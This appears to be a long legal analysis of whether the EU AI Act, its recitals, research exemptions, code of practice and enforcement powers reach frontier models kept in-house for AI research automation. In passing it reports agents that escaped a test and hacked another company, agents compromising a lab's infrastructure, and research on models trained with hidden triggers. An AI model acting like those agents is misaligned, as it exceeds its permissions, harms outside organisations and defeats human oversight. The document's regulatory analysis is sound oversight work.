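The AI Act's rules for systems do little about stolen weights or sabotage by an agent, but its chapter on general-purpose models addresses both. A provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. These duties would suit an internal research model, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to a model that its developer never releases.

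The break-in at Hugging Face made the Act's treatment of in-house models an urgent question. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. By October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*.

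### The gap in the articles

Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act applies to AI systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but to general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market. A research agent used by a developer's staff in the EU is therefore probably covered as a system, but no article makes putting into service a trigger for the model inside it.

Article 3(3) of the AI Act defines the provider of a model as a body that develops it and places it on the market. On a literal reading, a developer that never places its model on the market is not a provider and has none of a provider's duties.

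Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many different systems. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". This exclusion could cover only models that will later be placed on the market. It could also cover models that never will be, since they always remain at the pre-market stage. On that broader interpretation, even the most capable model in the world would not legally be a general-purpose model as long as its developer used it for research and never released it.

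### Recital 97, sentence by sentence

The AI Act's recitals are numbered explanations that come before its articles. The end of Recital 97 covers when the duties for general-purpose models begin.

Recital 97 repeats the articles' position that the duties should apply once a provider places the model on the market. It adds that if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system, and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model should also count as placed on the market. Because putting a system into service includes a provider's own use in the Union, this seems to cover a model inside an internal research agent.

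The recital then makes an exception for a provider's own model when it is used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. A model that summarises the minutes of staff meetings would probably meet both conditions, but one that ranks job applicants would not, because it affects the applicants' rights. The exception also suggests that, under the recital's preceding sentence, some internal use can count as placing a model on the market, since otherwise harmless internal uses would not need an exception.

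Under the fourth sentence, the most capable models, those with systemic risk, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential for harm. This comes straight after the exception and seems to limit it, which would mean that developers of frontier models could not rely on their use being internal. But "relevant" is vague, and a developer could argue that no obligation is relevant until it places the model on the market.

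Under the last two sentences of recital 97, the definition should not cover models used before market placement "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities", though a developer must comply if it later places such a model on the market. Article 3(63) does not include the word "sole". With that word, the exclusion would not apply to a research model that also drafts contracts for the legal department.

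### The Commission's interpretation

In the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, officials turned the middle of the recital into a test. A model that a provider builds into its own system, and puts into service, counts as placed on the market unless three conditions all hold:

- The provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties.
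- The use does not affect the rights of natural persons.
- The model is not a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

The last condition excludes most frontier models from the exception. A developer could use a model with systemic risk only for internal research and still not qualify.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, are less clear. Section 3.1.2 gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight involve access for outsiders, such as a download, a chatbot or a mobile app. The ninth is internal use for work that is essential to a product or service for third parties or that affects people's rights in the Union. The Commission added this example after its April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), which had no example of internal use.

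The added example does not mention systemic risk, so on its own it would not cover a frontier model used only for inessential research. However, the European Commission also repeats the recital's sentence about a provider using its own model in its own system, but omits the exception for internal processes. It adds that each case needs its own assessment.

Much could therefore depend on the word "essential", which the guidelines do not define. A model that screens customers' requests for dangerous content is probably essential to a chatbot service. A model that writes training code for the next chatbot is a harder case, because the company can keep selling its current product without it but may not be able to deliver the next one on time. As a developer delegates more research to its agents, it becomes harder to argue that their work is inessential.

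### How much weight each text carries

Only the articles create binding duties. In the 1989 case *Casa Fleischhandels*, which Pistillo cites, the Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. Pistillo also cites judgments from 1998 to 2026 holding that a recital cannot justify departing from a law's provisions.

Guidelines carry even less weight. The European Commission acknowledges that its own guidelines are not binding and that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it will still base its enforcement on them. A developer that disagrees with the guidelines may have to contest the Commission's enforcement before it can persuade the Court.

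The legal dispute is therefore whether the recital explains the definition of "placing on the market" or extends it when it treats a model inside an internal system as placed on the market. The Court can use the recital as an explanation, but a recital is the wrong part of the law in which to make a rule for a situation that the definition does not cover.

### The argument that the Act covers in-house models

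Pistillo finds the argument based on internal systems more persuasive than a broad reading of "placing on the market". Models used internally are often general-purpose, and they nearly always run inside an AI system. A developer that gives such a system to its EU staff puts it into service for its own use, and under Recital 97 the model then counts as placed on the market. The exception for internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

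On this view, Article 2(1)(a)'s failure to mention putting a model into service matters much less than it seems. Pistillo suggests, more speculatively, that legislators may have seen no need to mention this because a model in service is nearly always part of a system. Only models that nobody has built into a working system would remain outside the Act, and those have little practical use.

The purpose of the Act supports the same conclusion. If in-house general-purpose models and the systems containing them were exempt, the Act would still apply to internal systems built on narrower models, so a developer would have duties for its weaker internal tools but none for its most powerful ones. Article 55 also requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development and use, as well as its release.

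The broad reading of "placing on the market" also has some support. Pistillo relies on the guidelines' ninth example, which shows that the Commission does not think a model needs outside users. The objection that a placing on the market requires two parties is also weaker when an American developer gives a European subsidiary access to the model. The subsidiary is a separate legal person that uses the model for its business, so the developer arguably does supply the model to it.

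Andrš reaches a cautious version of this conclusion, that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act's scope just because it stays in-house. That warning is plainly right, but it is less certain that a court would uphold a fine.

### The argument that unreleased models stay outside

Zhang Ying argues the opposite in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (roughly, "When unreleased AI models come into the law's view"), a Chinese legal commentary published by Huxiu in 2026. The duties on documentation, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity depend on three definitions, which Zhang reads together. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before market placement, Article 3(3) makes placing a model on the market part of being its provider, and Article 3(9) defines that placement as first making the model available on the Union market. Zhang concludes that the model in the Hugging Face break-in,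 which OpenAI used only for internal research and never intended to release, was outside these definitions.

The Act's drafting history strengthens this argument. Negotiators dropped Parliament's wording about putting a model into service, and it would be odd for a recital to restore what they had removed from the articles.

The definition of a general-purpose model creates a deeper problem for the view that the Act covers models kept in-house. Under Recital 97, certain general-purpose models count as placed on the market, and those with systemic risk are always subject to the relevant duties. But if Article 3(63) excludes a research model, that model is not a general-purpose model, and neither provision can apply to it. The Huxiu commentary notes that the Commission can classify a model as carrying systemic risk on its own initiative, but this power also covers only general-purpose models.

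Some of the duties also suit unreleased models badly. A provider must publish a summary of its training content and prepare information for companies that want to build the model into their own products. A secret research model has no such companies, and publishing the summary would reveal that the model exists. Pistillo acknowledges that excluding in-house models might be consistent with the Act's design, since some commentators regard the duties for general-purpose models as a light version of those for systems.

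Defenders of coverage reply that the exclusion in Article 3(63) lasts only until the developer places the model on the market, and that giving EU staff a system containing the model does this. But the dispute is about whether internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The defenders assume that it can, and their opponents assume that it cannot.

How the developer uses the model could decide whether the Act covers it. If staff also use the model for human resources, legal work and customer support, it is hard to describe it as a research model, and the argument for coverage is the stronger one. If they use it only to develop other models, the developer has a serious defence under Article 3(63). That result is uncomfortable because automating AI R&D is among the internal uses that worry researchers most. Zhang also sees real room for interpretation, and the Court has not yet ruled.

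### New versions of a released model

The Huxiu commentary criticises legislators for regulating models as if they were finished, when developers usually build a frontier model by improving an existing one rather than training from scratch. The Commission's guidelines partly solve this problem, and their approach could bring many unreleased models under the Act.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities from a huge amount of data. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after market placement, is part of the same model's life. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, then uses months of reinforcement learning to make a much stronger version for its own researchers. The stronger version still counts as the January model, which is already on the market, so the exclusion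 for research before market placement no longer applies. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues throughout the model's life.

The European Commission's April draft was more favorable to developers. It would have treated the result of a developer's further training as a distinct model if the training significantly changed the systemic risk, and would have presumed such a change above roughly 3×10^24 operations. The final guidelines contain no such threshold for the original provider.

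If OpenAI's internal-only research model came from the same pre-training run as a released model, the argument over unreleased models may matter little in its case. A developer can avoid this result with a new pre-training run, which is expensive, but frontier developers start one from time to time anyway.

### The duty to notify within two weeks

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after a general-purpose model meets the threshold of 10^25 training operations or the provider learns that it will. Since companies reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks start then.

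In a short notification, the provider gives the estimated number of operations to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and explains how it made the estimate. It can also argue that the model is not among the most advanced or carries no systemic risk, but it cannot base this on safeguards it has added or plans to add. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

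The notification duty is the earliest trigger in the Act's rules for models, and it shows that the definition of "provider" in Article 3(3) must be broader than it appears. The definition must include companies that intend to place a model on the market. If it covered only companies that had already done so, nobody would ever have to notify before the end of training.

It is less clear that the duty binds a developer that does not plan to place its model on the market. The European Commission's questions and answers say that the duties during development concern models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". Its later page on the guidelines also refers to notification of models that are to be placed on the EU market, though elsewhere it says more broadly that providers must notify when developing a model with systemic risk. Officials had promised to clarify how the duties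 apply during development, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found no significant explanation in the final text.

A developer with no plans to release a model or use it internally in the EU probably does not have to notify the Commission. If it plans to give the model to EU staff, the answer depends on whether that use counts as placing the model on the market. The duty is hard to enforce because it depends on a company's private plans, which can change after training. A developer that later decides to release the model in the EU would have to notify at once, but the Commission would have lost the early warning.

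### The hypothetical model under each interpretation

If the hypothetical model's training run of 3×10^26 operations lasted 90 days at a steady pace, the model would reach 10^25 on the third day. The developer would have known this before training started. The table assumes a new pre-training run and a developer that already knows its plans for Europe.

| | Internal use in the Union counts | Only release counts |
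|---|---|---|
| Version A, notification | Around the start of training | Around the start of training |
| Version A, model on the market | 1 April 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| Version B, notification | Around the start of training | Never |
| Version B, model on the market | 1 April 2027 | Never |

Using the model in California during March does not place it on the market under either interpretation. This holds even if staff there send results to Europe, because the rule on output covers AI systems, not models, and Recital 97 applies only if the developer makes the system available on the market or puts it into service.

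In version A, the developer has some duties before either date. The European Commission considers that the duties to document training and to assess and reduce systemic risk also apply to the development of models intended for the market. A developer that plans a September release should therefore be assessing risks while its staff use the model in March. In version B, if only release counts, the developer has no duties under this chapter, even though its staff use the same model in the same way.

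The result changes if the developer made the model by further training one it had already released in Europe. Under the guidelines, the Act would then cover both versions from the beginning, including the month when only staff in California had access.

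## The AI Act's exemptions for research and development

A developer whose EU staff use an internal AI system has probably put it into service, but can still argue that the AI Act exempts the system as research. The Act has two general exemptions for research, in addition to the exclusion in Article 3(63), which concerns only general-purpose models. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls them the development-phase exemption and the scientific-use exemption, though the Act does not use these names. The development-phase exemption, in Article 2(8), covers work on a system that nobody has yet put to use, and the scientific-use exemption, in Article 2(6), covers a finished system in use for science.

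### Building a system and using one

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a system or model until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption covers even entirely commercial work. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, see it as protecting companies' internal research and development, as long as the product complies once they commercialise it.

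Article 2(6) has no such end point. It exempts systems and models that a developer "specifically developed" for scientific research and put into service for that "sole purpose", and the exemption lasts until they acquire another purpose. Their output is exempt too. A developer in California could therefore send an exempt system's findings to its Paris office without bringing the system under the Act.

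As Pistillo points out, Article 2(8) concerns the research that goes into a system before its deployment, whereas Article 2(6) concerns systems that themselves produce research. The difference matters for AI R&D automation because it involves two models at once. If staff ask an agent to design the training runs for the company's next model, Article 2(8) covers the work on the next model, which is still in development. The agent, however, is a working tool that the staff are using for the job they built it to do.

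Recital 25 supports this distinction. Under it, the Act still applies to any AI system that may be used to conduct research and development, unless the system qualifies for the scientific-use exemption in Article 2(6). So once a research agent is in service, only that exemption can take it outside the Act.

### When testing becomes use

Training and internal use can overlap, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6. A company that retrains its agent every few weeks might claim that the agent never leaves development.

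The definition of putting into service answers this claim well, because it depends on first use for the intended purpose, not on whether the provider has finished improving the system. Engineers who ask an agent to repeat experiments whose results they already know are testing it, but when they run the experiments it proposes because they want the results, they are using it, even if they also record its mistakes.

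The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Meszaros and colleagues discuss a diagnostic system that listens silently in a hospital room and sends data back to its developer. They think this may count as real-world testing even if no doctor ever sees a prediction. The definition is hard to apply to a research agent, since the company's computing cluster is both the laboratory and the place where the agent is meant to be used.

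The break-in at Hugging Face raises a different problem because the agents escaped from a test. The developer could credibly claim the exemption for the evaluation it had planned, but it is much less clear that the exemption covers the agents' unplanned actions on another company's computers. Even if it does, Article 2(8) requires exempt activities to comply with other EU law.

Lawyers also disagree about how much of a model's training Article 2(8) covers. In its summary, Apollo Research places planning, pre-training and later training outside the Act. Pistillo's more recent chapter more cautiously allows that the exemption may cover only some of these activities. A literal reading of the exemption would conflict with the duty to notify the Commission under Article 52(1), which can arise before training starts. Wernick and Meding suggest a way to avoid this conflict. They think general-purpose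 models have their own research exceptions, and that it is uncertain whether Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply to them at all. The notification duty is a good reason to accept their view of Article 2(8), at least for models the developer intends to release.

### "Specifically developed" for a "sole purpose"

As worded, the exemption in Article 2(6) does not cover most frontier models. A developer trains such a model to do many kinds of work and only later connects it to the tools that make it a research agent, so it is hard to say that the developer made the model specifically for science.

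A company might get round this by building a purely scientific system around a general-purpose model, a case Pistillo raises. The exemption refers to "AI systems or AI models", and the "or" could mean that the system qualifies even if the model does not. That seems a fair reading, but extending the exemption to the model as well would let a developer exempt almost any model by building one scientific tool on top of it.

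Meszaros and colleagues compare cases that differ in how a system is developed and how it is later used. A university that builds a program to analyse cancer images, and uses it only for laboratory research, is exempt. A university that buys a commercial diagnostic tool and uses it in the same way is not, because the manufacturer did not develop the tool solely for science. They cannot determine whether the exemption covers a team that starts building a tool to detect melanoma, changes its mind during development and finishes it purely for research. A strict reading would deny the exemption, a result they consider illogical.

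Recital 109 describes a broader exemption from the duties of general-purpose model providers. It covers people who develop *or* use these models for scientific research, so scientific use alone might be enough. Pistillo rejects this interpretation because a recital cannot override the article, which requires both scientific development and scientific use.

The "sole purpose" test is simpler to apply at any given time, because an agent that also reviews contracts or answers customers' questions fails it. But purposes change, and it is difficult for anyone outside a company to prove what the company originally intended.

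The exemption does not depend on who does the research. Meszaros and colleagues treat public or private status as only an indication. According to Wernick and Meding, commentators accept that a corporate unit such as Google Health could sometimes qualify, though they warn against reading the exemption so broadly that it weakens companies' obligations.

The exemption has its own release trigger, since publishing a system can end it. Wernick and Meding argue that Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service, which includes in-house research and direct supply to a research partner, but does not cover placing it on the market. Uploading a system to a public repository could count as placing it on the market, though it is disputed whether uploading research is a commercial activity, as the definition requires. A company may therefore have no duties under the Act while it studies a dangerous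 model in secret, but acquire some if it publishes the model so that others can check its findings.

### The comparison with chemicals law

The Act does not define scientific research, and Meszaros and colleagues note that EU law has no common definition. The best indication of the term's meaning is in Recital 25, which contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. Product-oriented research is exempt only until the resulting system is placed on the market or put into service.

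Pistillo interprets this contrast using the definitions of both kinds of research in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. Scientific research and development means experiments, analysis or research carried out under controlled conditions, on less than one tonne of a substance a year. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency describes controlled conditions as procedures that limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as allowing access only to qualified staff and collecting waste. Product and process orientated research and development means scientific development related to making a product or developing a substance further. The guidance gives the example of scaling up a production process in a pilot plant.

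Pistillo derives a test of scale and a test of purpose from these definitions. Scientific AI research would take place in controlled conditions and at laboratory scale. It would not aim to improve a company's products, training methods or model capabilities. The table shows how these tests apply to four cases.

| System | Scale | Purpose | Exempt under Article 2(6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to study deception | Laboratory | Understand a type of failure | Probably |
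| Small model built for interpretability research | Laboratory | Understand how models compute | Probably |
| Agent that makes better use of AI chips | Often the whole company | Cheaper or faster training | Probably not |
| Frontier agent that designs training runs | Very large | A more capable next model | Almost certainly not |

In the deception case, researchers deliberately give a model a flaw in order to study it. AI researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in laboratories. In one experiment that Pistillo cites, researchers trained models to have hidden triggers for bad behaviour, then applied safety training to see whether the behaviour survived. Nobody wants to sell such a model, and such experiments can be small and contained.

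Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. For this research, OpenAI trained models resembling the long-outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero so that their internal computations would be easier to separate. Such models have little other use. A frontier agent that *conducts* interpretability research is different because its developer did not build it specifically for that work.

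Better use of chips makes the company's production process more efficient, so REACH would treat work on it as product and process research. For example, Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, improved data centres, chip design and the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

An agent that designs training runs is an even clearer case, since its whole purpose is to produce a better model. A company that never intends to sell its models might argue that it has no product. This argument would fail under REACH's definition, which covers processes and further development as well as products. It is somewhat stronger under Recital 25, which mentions only product-oriented research.

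### Is large science still science?

One objection to the test of scale, which Pistillo raises, is that some very large projects are plainly science. A paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, had about 3,000 authors. Pistillo adds that advanced AI could support projects of similar size, and that the EU's treaties commit the Union to strengthening its scientific base.

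The objection is convincing against a size limit, but REACH may offer a better lesson than limiting size. Pistillo suggests that scientific research may face lighter rules because controlled conditions help to contain any damage. Even an enormous collider can be contained, but an agent with permission to change the code on a company's training cluster is harder to contain, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when agents compromised its research infrastructure. Containment would be a better test than scale, though the text of Article 2(6) doesn't require research to be either contained or small.

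A test based on purpose is closer to the wording of the Act, but the results of scientific research can later be used in products. An AI system might devise and test a new way for models to learn, purely as an experiment, and the company might then base its next generation of models on it. Pistillo accepts that this blurs the line between scientific and product-oriented research if purpose is the only test.

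Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model retroactively loses its exemption if it later proves commercially valuable, which the Act does not settle. It probably should not, because Article 2(6) depends on why the developer built the system and put it into service, and an unexpected application of the results does not change those reasons. If the developer starts using the system itself for commercial work, the exemption should end then.

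The more serious problem is that an AI company can find a commercial use for almost anything it learns about AI. Meszaros and colleagues warn that companies could present commercial projects as science to avoid regulation, but also recognise that honest researchers often cannot tell in advance whether their work will have applications. A supervisor would need evidence of a company's motives from the start of the project, because the company can easily describe them as scientific afterwards.

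### The broader idea of research in data protection law

Michèle Finck, a law professor in Tübingen, examined these difficulties in a 2025 article on the Act's "lost research exemption". According to the University of Tübingen, Finck found that the exemption may not give researchers the safe space legislators intended, and called for clearer guidance on interpreting it. Wernick and Meding, who draw on the article, call the scientific-use exemption precarious in practice. Researchers find it hard to predict when a project stops being scientific, especially if a private company is a partner.

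Pistillo also credits Finck with drawing a parallel to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Recital 159 of the GDPR calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, and it does not mention scale. If a court took the same approach to the AI Act, a company could plausibly call AI R&D automation scientific research.

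A court has good reasons not to apply the GDPR's broad definition of scientific research to the AI Act. Recital 25 of the AI Act contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, which would mean little if commercial technology development were also scientific. The GDPR has no equivalent contrast. A broad definition is also much easier to justify when it leads to a few adjustments than when it leads to a complete exemption. According to PANELFIT, a project that produced guidelines on data protection in research, the GDPR allows the EU or member states to limit certain individual rights, such as access to one's data, where those rights would seriously impair the research. The rest of the GDPR still applies, and so do safeguards. Article 2(6) of the AI Act, by contrast, exempts the whole system from the Act.

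Official guidance could resolve some of this, though the demand for it comes mainly from other fields. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice, records requests for clarity on both exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and product development. Wernick and Meding note that the Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus cited the needs of medical research to explain why such guidance was urgent. Guidance written for hospitals and drug companies may not clarify much about an agent that trains other models.

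### What the hypothetical developer could claim

The developer of the hypothetical model has a good argument that Article 2(8) covers its work on the research system before March 2027, though it may still have to notify the Commission about the model. In March, staff in California are using the system and no longer just testing it. For that month, the developer's better argument is that the system is used outside Europe, provided that no results reach Europe.

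On 1 April, colleagues in the EU office join them. The developer could still call the first few weeks a test if those colleagues only evaluate the system and nobody relies on its work. That claim becomes implausible once they give the system real research to do.

In version A, the developer almost certainly cannot claim the exemption in Article 2(6). It built a general-purpose model that it plans to sell in September, so scientific research cannot be the model's sole purpose. The developer's case is slightly stronger in version B, because it never releases the model and can restrict it to research. But the model's training was general, and if the model helps to build commercial successors, that work is product-oriented. The developer could credibly claim the exemption for a small, separate model that its EU researchers build only to study deception, as long as they keep it in-house and use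 it for nothing else.

For the main model in version B, the developer would have a stronger argument under Article 3(63), which requires neither a sole purpose nor scientific research. Even if that argument succeeded, the Act would still cover the research system built around the model.

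## The EU code of practice and the first enforcement cases

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, among other duties, but does not specify how or when. The code of practice supplies those details. Several of its commitments apply while a model is still in development or used only by its developer's staff, but the most informative documents are not due until the developer places the model on the market.

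The Commission published the code, drafted by independent experts, in July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described that chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

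### What signing changes

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories, and Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025.

Article 55 already binds providers, so signing the code creates no new legal duties. The article allows providers to rely on the code to show compliance, and a company that does not sign has to show it in some other way. Signing also does not guarantee safety from enforcement. The final text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), states in its objectives that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

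The benefits of signing the code are mostly practical. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments made in the code into account when it sets a fine.

Because the code is a way of complying with Article 55, it cannot extend the Act to models that the Act does not cover. If the Court of Justice decided that in-house models fall outside the Act, a signatory that ignored the code's provisions on internal use would break its commitment under the code but not the law. Until then, a signatory would find it awkward to argue that the Act excludes these models, because it has agreed in writing to manage the risks of models it is only developing or using internally.

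### What the code requires before release

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for managing systemic risk. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, a law firm's summary, notes that the plan should cover all models the company is developing, has on the market or is using. An established developer's plan should therefore cover its internal models, even those it does not intend to release.

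In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that model evaluations are integral "along the entire model lifecycle". To put the plan into effect, Measure 1.2 of the code sets out two levels of assessment. The lighter level consists of evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points chosen by the developer. The developer can define these points by elapsed time, computing power, stage of development or who has access to the model. The heavier level is a full process of identifying and analysing the risks, deciding whether they are acceptable and reducing them if they are not. The first full process is due before the developer places the model on the market.

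A developer could choose the first day of internal use as a trigger point, which would be close to METR's recommendation to test before widespread internal use. But the code does not require this, and the lighter evaluations do not have to meet its quality standards for full evaluations.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may then continue developing, marketing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. As written, this is the code's strongest rule on internal use, because a developer that finds the risks unacceptable has to reduce them before its own staff can keep using the model. The rule is weaker in practice because the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the full assessment that would apply those criteria properly may come only after months of internal use.

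The code's security commitments apply even before a model is released. Signatories agree to protect a model and the hardware it runs on throughout its life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The only exemption is for models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. If the Act covers an unreleased frontier model, its developer has to guard it against theft for as long as a copy exists.

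Signatories also agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. They must submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline is two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

The provisions closest to AI R&D automation concern the Model Report, the main document that a signatory sends to the AI Office about a particular model. Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, the developer must also describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how future versions may differ.

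These measures could give the AI Office some information about a model that never gets its own report. If a developer keeps its best model in-house and uses it to improve a weaker model that it sells, the developer should mention in the weaker model's report that other AI models will help develop that model. However, the description can be very general, and Measure 7.3 does not require a safety assessment of the in-house model.

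Pistillo points out that the code also lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a possible source of systemic risk. The list, in Appendix 1.3, also includes capabilities such as long-term planning and evading human oversight. A signatory has to consider these sources when it works out what could go wrong.

The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. AI R&D automation is not a separate item on this list. The code covers it mainly under loss of control, which it describes as including risks from models that create or improve other models on their own. The code sets no level of automation at which a developer must stop or notify anyone. A company could greatly speed up its research and still decide, under its own criteria, that the risk is acceptable.

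The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has 10. The third draft also left out performance indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead, which makes the date of each report more important.

### When each document is due

The table applies the code's deadlines to the hypothetical model, assuming that its developer has signed the code and that only release counts as placing the model on the market.

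| Document or step | Deadline in the code | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and two weeks before market placement | Early in training | No deadline |
| Lighter evaluations | At trigger points the developer chooses | During training and internal use | Not required |
| Full risk assessment | Before market placement | Before 1 September 2027 | Never |
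| Model Report | By market placement | 1 September 2027 | Never |
| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models on the market | About 1 March 2028 | Never |

In version A, staff use the model for six months before the AI Office receives a report on it. The report must explain how the developer used the model to build other models, but by then that work may be finished. The developer can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late, by 22 September, if it sends a shorter interim report first and the office believes it is acting in good faith.

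The Commission's reading of Recital 97 suggests that giving the model to EU staff counts as placing it on the market. If it does, the full assessment and the Model Report are due by 1 April 2027 in both versions. The AI Office would then get the report five months earlier in version A, and would get one in version B, where it otherwise would not. The developer would still have used the model in California for a month before any report.

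A better deadline for internal use would not require new kinds of documents, because the Model Report already includes the right questions about AI R&D automation. The developer would only have to answer them before its staff start relying on the model.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with a provider about how it meets the rules. The office can use formal powers if these do not settle its concerns.

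Christoph describes three powers of the AI Office, in order of increasing severity. Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require access to the model, including its source code. The grounds for an evaluation include insufficient information from the provider and an alert about systemic risk from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. Article 93 lets the office order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, the office can order the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

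The office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it demands access or orders changes. If the provider offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by agreeing to change their behaviour.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101(1) applies the same limit to ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, although Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for those failures. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, including how providers must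 give access and how they can respond to preliminary findings.

These powers were designed for a model with customers, and some lose much of their force when there are none.

| Power | Use against a model kept in-house |
|---|---|
| Information request | Probably works if the developer has another model on the EU market |
| Evaluation | Works only if the Act covers the in-house model |
| Order to reduce risks | Works only if the Act covers the in-house model |
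| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Has little effect, though a restriction could block a later release |
| Fine | Works if the developer broke a duty that applied |

Information requests are the most useful of these powers. A company that sells even one general-purpose model in the EU is a provider, so the AI Office can request whatever information it needs to check the company's compliance. The Office can easily justify questions about an internal model if the company used it to build or test the released one. A developer with nothing on the EU market could reply that it is not a provider.

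An evaluation is harder to justify legally. The AI Office can demand access only to a general-purpose model, and an in-house research model may not count as one because of the exclusion in Article 3(63). The company could refuse access and argue this point in court, and the case would probably last longer than the period of internal use that worried the office.

Withdrawal and recall have almost no effect on a model that nobody outside the company uses. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who regards market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools but says a provider can get round it by responding that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. Pandit suggests that regulators could clarify what protective measures they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until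 its developer has fixed a safety problem. Such measures would suit internal models much better than a recall because they control what the model can do rather than who can buy it.

The size of a fine depends on the company's total turnover, whether or not the model earned any money. The Commission must still show that the company broke a duty, and for an in-house model the dispute would again be about whether any duty existed.

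Staffing is another constraint. In mid-2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders backed by Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others. Its backers warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verification matters even more for internal models, because no customer or outside researcher can notice that a developer's account is wrong.

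### Mythos Preview and Europe

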